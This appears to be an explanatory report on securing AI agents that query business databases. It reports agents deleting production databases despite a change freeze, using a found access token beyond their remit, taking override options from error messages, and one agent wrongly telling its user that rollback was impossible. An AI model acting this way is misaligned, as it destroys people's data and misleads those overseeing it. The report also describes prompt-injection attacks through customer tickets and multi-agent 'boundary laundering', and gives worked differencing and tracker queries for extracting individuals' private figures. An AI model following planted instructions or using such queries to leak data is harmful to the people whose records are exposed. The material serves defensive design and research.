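A time limit cancels a query that runs too long. But a PostgreSQL session can change its own time limit, so the operator also needs an outside process that can cancel queries. Time limits also do little against an agent that runs hundreds of quick queries in a loop, so the software also needs to limit the total time or number of queries per request.

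Row limits control how much a query returns, but not how much work the database does to run it. Counting every payment returns one row but may require reading the whole table. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), the database-tool company Prisma gives an example that stops queries at 10,000 rows or one second. With that row limit, an agent could still read a million customers in 100 queries unless the session also had a total limit. Prisma applies its limits in the application, so they don't cover an agent that connects directly to the database.

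Many cloud databases charge for the data or computing time that queries use, and operators can set a spending quota. A quota limits the bill, but an attacker who uses it up can stop the managers from working for the rest of the day. Giving each user a separate quota reduces this problem.

### Databases deleted without an attacker

Permissions also matter when nobody is attacking. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. But the agent could still write to the database, so the freeze depended on the model following it.

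The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. He tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development and should never have been able to delete production data. The company began separating development and production databases automatically. This separation would have prevented the loss even if the model followed instructions no better than before.

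Similar accidents followed with newer models. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup. According to the hosting company Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's computer while trying to fix an unrelated problem (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to the whole Railway account. Railway's systems accepted the agent's request and deleted the storage volume that held the database.

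TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder blamed Railway more than the model, because one request could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. PocketOS began rebuilding its data by hand, but Railway later said it had recovered everything. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested this way. Database permissions could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database. The token should have had a narrower scope, and the agent should not have had access to it.

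On 28 July 2026 a Claude Opus 5 agent emptied the live Supabase database of a developer's personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the agent gave a Prisma command the address of the live database instead of a disposable "shadow" database. Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of each run without confirmation. The project lost all 22 tables, although the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, attributes the accident partly to the agent's direct access to production, with no isolation, restricted login or manual approval.

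Madden blames the tools more than the agents and argues that warnings don't work. When a safety check stops a command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the check, and an agent trying to complete its task may use it. Prisma 8 no longer has a shadow database or a command to reset the database. Prisma has an interest in recommending its new version, but Madden also admits that no tool can stop an agent with production credentials from connecting directly to the database. Prisma therefore plans a service that makes the changes for the agent, so the agent never needs those credentials.

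Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count covers many kinds of agents, so it is weak evidence of how often database agents cause such damage. The agents in the three cases above were writing software and needed to change databases at some point. An analysis agent usually doesn't need to, and with a login that can only read the necessary columns, it couldn't delete tables.

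### Do tight permissions make the analysis worse?

The main objection to these controls is that companies buy data agents to answer questions they haven't planned for. DATA 2027 concedes that agents often need broad access to be useful and that good row rules are hard to write. Datadog Security Labs likewise says that the business needs of agents often conflict with traditional security. If a manager asks whether refunds are more common among customers who live far from a warehouse, an agent that can't read addresses can't answer.

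Row rules can also make an answer misleading, because the database leaves forbidden rows out of the result without raising the error it would raise for a forbidden column. If Anna asks for the company's refund total, the agent may add up only her own payments and present the sum as the company's. The operator can reduce this risk by telling the model which rows each user's queries cover and having the software state that coverage beside every answer.

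Some restrictions barely reduce the agent's usefulness. If the agent uses Anna's permissions, it can still answer any question that she could have answered herself with the same data. The shop can also use different logins for different tasks, as long as ordinary software, not the model, chooses the login. Pedro and colleagues suggest rewriting queries partly because blocking them can be too rigid. An administrator who starts with narrow access can learn from failed queries what managers need. For the warehouse question, a view with each customer's approximate distance would be enough.

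The conflict is harder to avoid when someone investigates a disputed refund and needs the ticket, the customer's name and the payment together. Malicious instructions in the ticket could then influence an agent that has legitimate access to all three. The shop can limit the agent's login to that customer's records during the task, so that a successful attack can't reach the rest of the table. This doesn't work for questions about all customers, where the safest choice is often to let the agent read only totals. Even then, someone may be able to work out a single customer's payment by subtracting one permitted total from another.

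## Can permitted queries add up to a leak?

An agent that is allowed to read only totals can still leak one person's figure to an inside user who asks the right questions. A manager who is already allowed to open the individual records doesn't need to do this.

### Subtracting one total from another

Wang and colleagues describe the simplest case. A tax agency's agent may report totals but no individual's tax, and the North region has only one taxpayer. With invented amounts, an employee could ask for these two totals:

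```sql
SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers;
-- 12,480,000
SELECT SUM(tax) FROM taxpayers WHERE region <> 'North';
-- 12,310,000
```

The difference, 170,000, is exactly what the taxpayer in North paid. Researchers call this differencing.

A common safeguard is a minimum group size, such as refusing any total that covers fewer than 10 people. This blocks a direct query about North. But if the table has 500 taxpayers, the two queries above cover 500 and 499 people, so both pass.

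Differencing also works over time. If the shop's refund total rises by $85 between Monday and Tuesday and only one customer received a refund in that time, anyone who saw both totals can work out that the refund was $85.

Database permissions don't prevent a leak built up over several queries, because the user is allowed to run each one. *Secure Databases* (1979), by Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, pointed out that access controls keep no history of the information already given out. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning therefore treat inference control, their term for protection against deducing confidential data from query results, as a separate kind of safeguard.

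### Trackers

The database could also refuse queries that leave out too few people, which would prevent the leak in the tax example. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a slightly longer series of queries gets around this rule too.

Their example is a college with 12 employees, whose database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. A query for the salaries of female computer science professors matches one person, and a query for everyone else's matches 11, so the database refuses both. It does answer these:

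| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The last two groups together include everyone once and Dodd twice. Subtracting the first two totals from the last two leaves her salary, $15,000.

The condition "men" is a tracker. It adds enough other people to a forbidden query to make the query acceptable, and the user then subtracts them. If *C* is the forbidden small group, *T* is the tracker and *q* is the total for a group, the calculation is:

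$$q(C)=q(C\text{ or }T)+q(C\text{ or not }T)-q(T)-q(\text{not }T)$$

For a database with *n* records and a minimum group size of *k*, any condition that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records works as a tracker for every forbidden small group. If the shop had 10,000 customers and a minimum group size of 10, any condition that matches between 20 and 9,980 customers would work.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. Denning and colleagues found a version with two trackers that can work until the minimum reaches a third of all records, at which point the database refuses about two-thirds of possible group sizes. Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 queries.

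The method works only if the attacker knows enough to single out the person and the records do not change between queries. Colleagues often know each other's department and job, so the first condition is easy to meet inside a company. The paper concludes that "compromise is straightforward and cheap", and that no database can offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses.

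### Approximate answers can also reveal the data

If exact statistics can leak data, the database could add a small error to each answer. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows how large the errors must be to prevent this.

They modelled a database as a list of *n* zeros and ones, for example whether each customer has asked for a refund. A query names some customers and returns the number of ones among them. Suppose there are three customers, A, B and C. The answer is 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. Only one list fits these answers, so they reveal that A and C asked for refunds and B didn't, even though each query covered two people.

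When answers are approximate, more than one list may fit them, but each new answer rules some out. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole list with a manageable number of queries. For 10,000 customers, √*n* is 100, so rounding each count to the nearest five would offer little protection against an attacker who could ask enough questions. To prevent this, the system has to add larger errors or limit the number of answers it gives.

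### Differential privacy

Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that publishing accurate statistics about a group can expose its members even when access control works. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to each answer, so that a given answer is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's records are included.

More precisely, let *M* be the procedure that produces the answer, and let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ only in one person's records. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*:

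$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Including someone's records can make an answer at most about 5% more likely when ε = 0.05, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

For counts and sums, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak there. Its scale, *b*, depends on Δ, the most that one person can change the result:

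$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

The average size of the error equals *b*, and about 5% of errors are larger than 3*b*.

Privacy costs add up. Someone who asks *m* questions can combine the answers, so the total cost is at most:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_m$$

An operator can therefore set a total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. Suppose the tax agency allows a total of 1 and divides it equally among 20 queries, or 0.05 each:

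| Statistic | Most one person can change it | Noise scale with 20 queries | Noise scale with one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of taxpayers | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Total tax, counting at most 200,000 per person | 200,000 | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |

The noise now hides the 170,000 paid by the taxpayer in North. But an average error of 4,000,000 is about a third of the true total, so the answer is also useless to an honest analyst.

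### What this means for business analysis

Noise that shifts a result by 20 on average hardly matters in a count of 5,000 refunds, but it would make a count of 30 useless. Sums need more noise, because one large payment can change them a lot. However, the noise doesn't grow with the number of people, so a tax total 1,000 times as large would have an average error of only about 0.03%.

In October, the shop refunded $100,000. If it counts at most $200 per customer and uses 0.05 of the privacy budget, the noise adds an average error of $4,000, or 4%, which is accurate enough to spot a large increase. If a manager wants the total broken down by 50 products, each figure still has an average error of $4,000, but the average product has only $2,000 in refunds. A lower cap would reduce the noise, but it would also leave out more of the real refunds and make the total too low.

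Differential privacy adds noise to answers, so it suits broad trends better than accounts that have to match to the cent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, object that this noise makes text-to-SQL systems less accurate. An operator can start with the accuracy a decision needs and use the smallest privacy budget that achieves it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in data agents, consider this a natural starting point for agents with an analytical goal. It makes better use of the budget, but privacy loss still accumulates across queries.

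The method protects individuals, so it doesn't hide a company secret such as total revenue. It also doesn't cover the text of tickets that the agent reads directly. Software has to add the noise before a result reaches the model, because a model with the exact figure in its context may repeat it.

The label "differentially private" also means little without the value of ε and the rules for how queries use it up. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the technique is relatively mature, and large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully, but a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims.

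### What agents add

In 1979, a person had to design the series of queries, run them and do the arithmetic. An agent can write dozens of queries for one request and keep all the results in its context, so even a tracker search that takes 1,024 queries is no longer much work.

Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can also piece together protected data by itself while working on a broad task, so even an honest user could cause a leak. For example, if a manager asks the agent to explain each region's share of the total, the agent may calculate a figure that the database would have withheld.

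Some leaks take only a few steps. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured disclosure by groups of cooperating agents over 20 steps. The average disclosure score rose from 0.020 after the first step to 0.321 after the twentieth, but about 60% of first-time disclosures happened between the first and third steps, and the study found no evidence that disclosure kept building up steadily. It didn't test differencing, but that can take as few as two queries, so a limit that applies only to unusually long sessions would miss it.

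Agents with long-term memory can also disclose information by combining facts from separate conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) found that removing the clues that linked stored records reduced these disclosures but also weakened connections the agent needed for its work.

### Whose queries should count together?

An operator can check each query separately or keep a running total for each session, each user or the whole database. The choice determines how easily people can get around the limit:

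| Limit | How one user can get around it | What colluding users gain |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each query | Ask two permitted questions | Little, since one user can already do it |
| Budget per session | Start a new session | Several sessions at once |
| Budget per user | Get a second account | The sum of their budgets |
| One budget for everyone | No way, if every query counts | Nothing |

Suppose Anna asks for the total tax and her colleague Ben asks for the total without North. They can subtract Ben's answer from Anna's to get North's tax. A check on each person's query history would miss this because each of them asked only one of the two questions.

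Noise makes it harder to combine answers into a leak, but collusion still weakens the guarantee. Ten users with a privacy budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 10. The bound on how much one person's records can change the likelihood of an answer then rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. If all ten ask for the same count, they can also average out much of the noise. The software can prevent this averaging by storing the first noisy answer and giving it to everyone, which uses no extra privacy budget.

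A shared budget protects against collusion, but one busy analyst, or one agent stuck in a loop, can use it up for the whole company. It also runs out in normal use. If the Monday summary uses 0.05 a week, a budget of 1 lasts 20 weeks. The operator can renew it, but the privacy loss keeps adding up for customers whose records stay in the table.

### Systems that enforce limits on agents

Some recent systems use a model to judge whether a query is safe. In *Query, Don't Train* (2025), an agent makes predictions from patient records using only statistics that cover at least two patients. A second model checks each query against a list of rules, including limits on repeated or overlapping queries. A minimum of two is very low, since anyone who knows one patient's value can subtract it from the pair's total to get the other's. The paper says a real deployment would use a firewall for this check.

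Liu and colleagues trained two models to compare each new question with the earlier ones in the session and refuse if the answers together would reveal protected data. The training examples covered nine attack patterns, including pairs of queries like those in the tax example. On their own benchmark, the better model judged 84.6% of cases correctly and refused about 16% of harmless requests. On an older benchmark, where guessing would get about half right, it judged only 64.4% correctly. The models check only one session's history, so Anna and Ben could still compare answers.

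Other systems count disclosures in ordinary software:

- *AVEC* (2025) gives each user a privacy allowance for questions that their device sends to a remote model. No question can cost more than the user has left, and questions that the device can answer itself are free.
- *PlanTwin* (2026) lets a cloud model plan a task while local software decides which details of each object to disclose. In 60 tasks with four different planning models, the agents used about 60% of the budget on average, and no object exceeded its limit. Usage was similar for all four, which suggests that the local software controlled it.
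- *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) divides a fixed budget unevenly, giving more to the values that most affect the result. Other things being equal, a value with four times the influence gets twice the budget.

These designs show that software can enforce a budget whatever the model does. But *AVEC* protects a user's questions rather than a company's database, and *PlanTwin* counts disclosed fields, which doesn't limit what someone can deduce from them. Lahjouji and Colaco still consider it an open problem to track a privacy budget across a whole agent session. They also know of no method that combines such a budget with access rules and other protections into one guarantee.

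A shop that needs exact figures can use a simpler method that Denning and colleagues discuss. The shop divides its records into fixed blocks and answers questions only about whole blocks. For example, the agent might see refund totals by region and month, with small regions merged until each block covers at least 10 customers. Subtracting one total from another can then reveal the total for a block, but not for a single customer within it.

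The protection weakens if the shop updates a block after a single late refund, or if it also publishes totals by product, because users can then compare the two sets. Even a small, fixed set of statistics can leak. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) used such a set, from a US Census dataset, to infer people's private attributes. The attack flagged 14% of the cases it was looking for and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of the others. The paper recommends testing statistics against such attacks before releasing them.

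## Can the pipeline stop untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions?

Limiting what users can learn from totals does not protect against a customer who writes instructions to the agent in a ticket. Permissions restrict what the agent can reach if it follows those instructions, and filters make it less likely to follow them, but the ticket's text still influences the agent's next action. Some newer designs try to remove that influence altogether.

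Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for whoever receives it, so it can't include a link that leaks data. Because a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, the aim is to leave it no harmful action to take when it does.

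### Keeping reading apart from acting

The table applies five of the paper's patterns to the shop.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What a hostile ticket can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a prepared query, and software shows the result directly to the manager | Nothing to the agent, because the model never sees the ticket |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any of them runs | Change the content of a planned email |
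| Isolated processing of each record | A separate model call puts each ticket in a category, and ordinary code counts the categories | Get itself counted in the wrong category |
| Two models | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the tickets | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the program reads any data | Distort the values that the program handles |

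A sixth pattern removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer. This protects against malicious users more than against malicious text in tickets.

A tool with fixed queries counts as an action selector only if the results bypass the model. Otherwise, a sentence planted in the data can still influence which query the model picks next.

Processing each ticket separately limits how much one ticket can affect the results. Suppose 300 tickets arrive in a week and one contains a planted instruction. If a single model reads all of them to write a summary, that instruction can affect the whole summary. The hostile ticket can change each count by at most one if a separate call labels each ticket "torn", "wrong size", "late" or "other". Software has to reject any reply that isn't on the list, since free text could carry the instruction to the next model. The drawback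 is that the counts don't identify a new kind of fault, such as dye that stains, because it is labelled "other".

Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023. The planning model refers to the tickets by a name, such as `$tickets`, and never sees their contents. It can have the second model summarise `$tickets` and store the result as `$summary`, then request an email containing `$summary`. Ordinary software inserts the summary text when it sends the email.

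### What an agent loses when it can't see its results

One of the paper's ten case studies is an agent that writes SQL, analyses the results in Python and repeats both steps until it considers the answer good enough. The attacker may control the question or the database's contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the database and Python, with no safeguards | Nothing | Nothing, and people who know no SQL can analyse data |
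| The model writes code, and only the code handles the data | The model, against text planted in the database | The agent can't read its results and decide what to do next |
| Python runs in a sandbox | The production system, against harmful code | No loss of usefulness, but data can still leak through the analysis |
| Users approve each step, or classifiers check the traffic | Some protection at every step | Too many requests for approval, or false alarms and missed attacks |

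In the second design, the generated code does the calculations and draws the charts, so a planted sentence never reaches a model. This blocks stored injection, but not a hostile request from the user. It also doesn't block injection through sample values that the software adds to the context beforehand, as Genie's software does.

The loss of feedback matters because first queries are often wrong. Suppose the model looks for `product = 'jacket'`, but the shop stores the name as "Men's jacket". The query finds no rows, and the program reports that there were no refunds. An ordinary agent would probably look up the product names after getting no rows, but this agent can't see the result. The code could tell the model whether the answer looks sufficient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this step.

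Code alone can count the tickets that contain the word "seam", but if a manager wants a summary of the complaints, a person or a model has to read them. The case study compares the designs by argument and doesn't measure how many questions each could answer.

### Writing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a program written in advance with a second model that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

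1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
3. When the program needs to understand some text, it sends it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planning model doesn't see the reply.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against the operator's security policy.

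If a manager asks for an emailed summary of this week's refund complaints, the program might look like this:

```python
rows = run_query("""SELECT body FROM tickets
                    WHERE opened_on >= '2026-11-30'""")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the refund complaints", rows)
send_email(to="refund managers", body=summary)
```

Text in a ticket can't add a line to this program, because the program was written before anything read the ticket. The policy might also prohibit emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

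Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment. It lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because a task needed a step that became apparent only after the program had read some data. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued. In the shop, that could mean presenting September's refunds as October's.

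These tests left out the policy checks in step 4, so they measure only the penalty from separating planning from reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a coordinating agent, an SQL agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. Neither the coordinator nor the SQL agent followed it, but the summary that the coordinator put in its request to the notification agent included the instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

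The researchers call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in almost any hierarchy of such agents that includes a source of untrusted data. To prevent it, they pass instructions and data separately, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the extra separation. The separation lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still work.

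The shop could have the same problem with only one agent if a database function summarises tickets without recording that the summaries are also untrusted.

Tracking where values came from is also hard to program correctly. For example, a program might change a variable only when a secret balance meets some condition. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program leaves it alone. The unchanged value can still reveal something about the balance, and the program may treat it as public. Garby and colleagues found this gap. They also found that the way CaMeL retries blocked programs could reveal a secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python's many hard-to-analyse features and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

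### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose one action at a time but restricts its choices according to what it has read. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines data, the software also combines the labels. The result is trusted only if all its inputs are trusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result:

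$$\text{readers}(x \text{ and } y)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

For example, if Anna and Ben may read `payments`, and Anna and Carla may read `tickets`, only Anna may read a report that uses both.

Before a tool call, the software can apply two rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Data may go to a group *R* only if everyone in the group may read it:

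$$R\subseteq\text{readers}(\text{data})$$

These rules would block much of what an ordinary agent does, because one ticket makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results outside the context and gives the planning model only their names. A quarantined model can read the results and return its answer under another name. If the planning model needs to see the answer before it can continue, the software can restrict it to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A hostile ticket can still cause a wrong answer, but an answer from a fixed list can't carry a new instruction.

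Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful attacks in separate tests, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misclassified.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
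| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES reduced average task completion across the four areas from about 84% to 50%. The policy checks alone reduced it to 42%, so hiding the data recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks widened from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy prohibits.

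The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew where the attacks would appear. An operator has to work this out. If the shop's operator labels `tickets` as untrusted but forgets the text that customers typed into `customers`, the checks won't detect an attack hidden there.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the software hides untrusted results from the main model by default. Developers can instead let the model read them and rely on the checks before each tool call. By default, the framework also treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which is risky. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run normally stays untrusted, so a harmless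 ticket can block a legitimate action later. Developers can have the software ask a person to decide when that happens.

### The refund question with and without labels

Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise this week's refund complaints and email the summary to the refund team. One complaint contains an instruction to fetch payment records and send them to an outside address.

| Step | Unprotected agent | Agent with labels |
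|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tickets | Their text enters the model's context | Software stores the text, labels it untrusted and gives the planning model only a name |
| Read them | The model that holds the tools reads the planted instruction | A quarantined model reads it and writes a summary, which is also untrusted |
| Choose the next action | The model may query `payments` | The planning model has not seen the instruction and continues with the manager's request |
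| Send the email | The model may send payment records to the attacker | Software checks that the recipients came from the manager's request and may read the tickets |

If the planning model opened the tickets itself, its context would become untrusted and the software could refuse to send the email. With labels, the software can therefore block an outward channel when it is dangerous without removing it permanently, so the same agent could still send an email after a question that involved no customer text.

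The labelled agent can still send a false summary. The planted text might make the quarantined model leave out the torn jackets or write that nobody complained. Costa and colleagues give the example of an empty summary. An operator could prohibit emails with untrusted content, but then the agent couldn't email any summary of customers' tickets.

The quarantined model could also put a link in the summary that, when opened, sends details from other customers' tickets to the attacker. The email passes the confidentiality check because its recipients are allowed to read those tickets. The software should remove links and images from the summary before sending it, even though the planning model behaved correctly.

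A ticket can also supply a bad value for a permitted action. Suppose the shop lets the agent issue refunds, and the program takes the amount from the ticket. The customer can't make the agent call a different tool, but can ask for $850 instead of $85. So the refund tool's rule has to cover the amount as well as the decision to call the tool.

If the program contains a choice, untrusted data may also decide which option it takes. For example, the manager might ask the agent to suspend sales of any product with more than 20 complaints. An attacker could then file enough false complaints to get a competitor's product suspended. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because the program included both options from the start.

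### Data-flow rules inside the database

An agent's query can join trusted and untrusted columns, so software outside the database may mislabel the result. The database has better information because it can trace each row of the answer to the stored rows that contributed to it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes using this information for data-flow control, a set of rules about how a query may combine and use data that its login is already allowed to read.

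Their rule against prompt injection assumes that every table has a `sanitized` column. New text from users or agents starts as false, and becomes true after a check, such as a review by a person. The rule for the shop's tickets would be:

```text
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The first line limits the rule to queries that use `tickets`. The second requires every ticket used to produce a result row to have passed the check, and the third removes any result row that breaks the rule. A stricter version can stop the whole query.

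To enforce the rule, software rewrites the agent's SQL so that the database checks the condition while it runs the query. A count of complaints per product would become:

```sql
SELECT product, COUNT(*) AS complaints
FROM tickets
GROUP BY product
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

This example also shows that the rule can block too much. If 200 people complained about a jacket and one ticket is still unchecked, the jacket disappears from the results, even though a count can't carry an instruction. The operator would need a different rule for counts. The protection also depends on the check, because a planted sentence that passes it will be labelled safe.

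The early version added almost no running time to most of the standard business queries in the test. Recording the full origins of every result instead can make queries more than 10,000 times slower, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a more capable successor, tested on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. It also added close to no running time on average, although one of the standard queries was an exception. These speed tests used one simple rule at a time.

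The new version can also require that data written to one table come from another. If the shop's agent records refunds in a table called `refunds`, a rule could look like this:

```text
SOURCE REQUIRED payments SINK refunds
CONSTRAINT payments.payment_id = refunds.payment_id
  AND refunds.amount <= payments.amount
ON FAIL KILL
```

The database would reject a refund for an invented payment, or one larger than the original payment. The customer who asked for $850 would get at most the $85 they had paid. The rule doesn't check whether the customer deserved the refund, so someone could still obtain one by lying in a ticket.

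Both versions check one query at a time, so they can't prevent differencing. They also stop tracking a ticket's text once it reaches the model, which may use it in a later query or an email.

In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) extend the rules to the rest of the agent's work. Their software records the user's request and each tool's inputs and outputs as database tables, and treats a proposed tool call as a new row. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and shows the model which rule the call broke and where an acceptable value could come from. The model can then correct the call and continue.

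### Can a general-purpose agent be secure?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents that can do only certain kinds of tasks.

Garby and colleagues show that some guarantees can cover a much wider range of agents. They designed a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and used the proof checker Lean to verify its security properties. The proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof can't ensure that the operator has labelled the data correctly or chosen suitable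 rules.

A more practical objection is that agents complete fewer tasks with these defences. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that older benchmarks make defences look too good, because a fixed plan is enough for most of their tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing data. AgentDyn has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. They all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying.

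Agents using defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn. Some filters classified the benchmark's helpful instructions as attacks and reduced task completion almost to zero. In a database, the same mistake could make an agent miss useful guidance in column comments.

The results in *Environment Steering* suggest that safety doesn't always reduce usefulness. Using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, the system completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. It outperformed nine other defences and completed more tasks than the same agent with no defence. The feedback made most of the difference:

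| What happens after a blocked call | Change in completed tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | −36.2% | About 0% |
| The agent receives a general warning | −10.5% | About 0% |
| The agent learns which rule it broke and what it may use instead | +6.5% | About 0% |

This is good evidence that operators shouldn't simply stop an agent whenever it breaks a rule, but it doesn't show that they can secure any agent this way. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote rules for each benchmark task, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. A manager who asks an unexpected question would need suitable rules for that question. Some rules relied on a language model to judge whether a piece of text contained instructions, so they could fail in the same way as other classifiers. The AgentDyn tests used only one style of attack.

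How much these restrictions interfere with the agent's work also depends on the task. Most refund questions end with an answer to a manager, so the agent rarely needs to take a consequential action after reading tickets. The shop could allow further read-only queries but remove links from the agent's answers and restrict its email to a fixed group, which would block few ordinary questions. If a manager wants the agent to read complaints and do whatever the customers ask, the tickets have to influence its actions, and the shop can only limit which actions customers may request.

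## What do sandboxes and network isolation stop?

Software that checks tool calls can stop an agent from running a Python program, but it has little control over what the program does once it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the program can start other programs, which checks inside the agent's software can't monitor. The operating system can restrict all of these programs, and a sandbox uses such restrictions to limit which files, credentials and network connections the agent's code can reach.

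The shop's agent uses Python to calculate the share of tickets that mention torn seams. This code needs the ticket text and a few libraries, but not the internet, the database password or anyone's files. If a planted ticket causes the agent to include an upload command in the code, a well-configured sandbox blocks the upload.

### Levels of isolation

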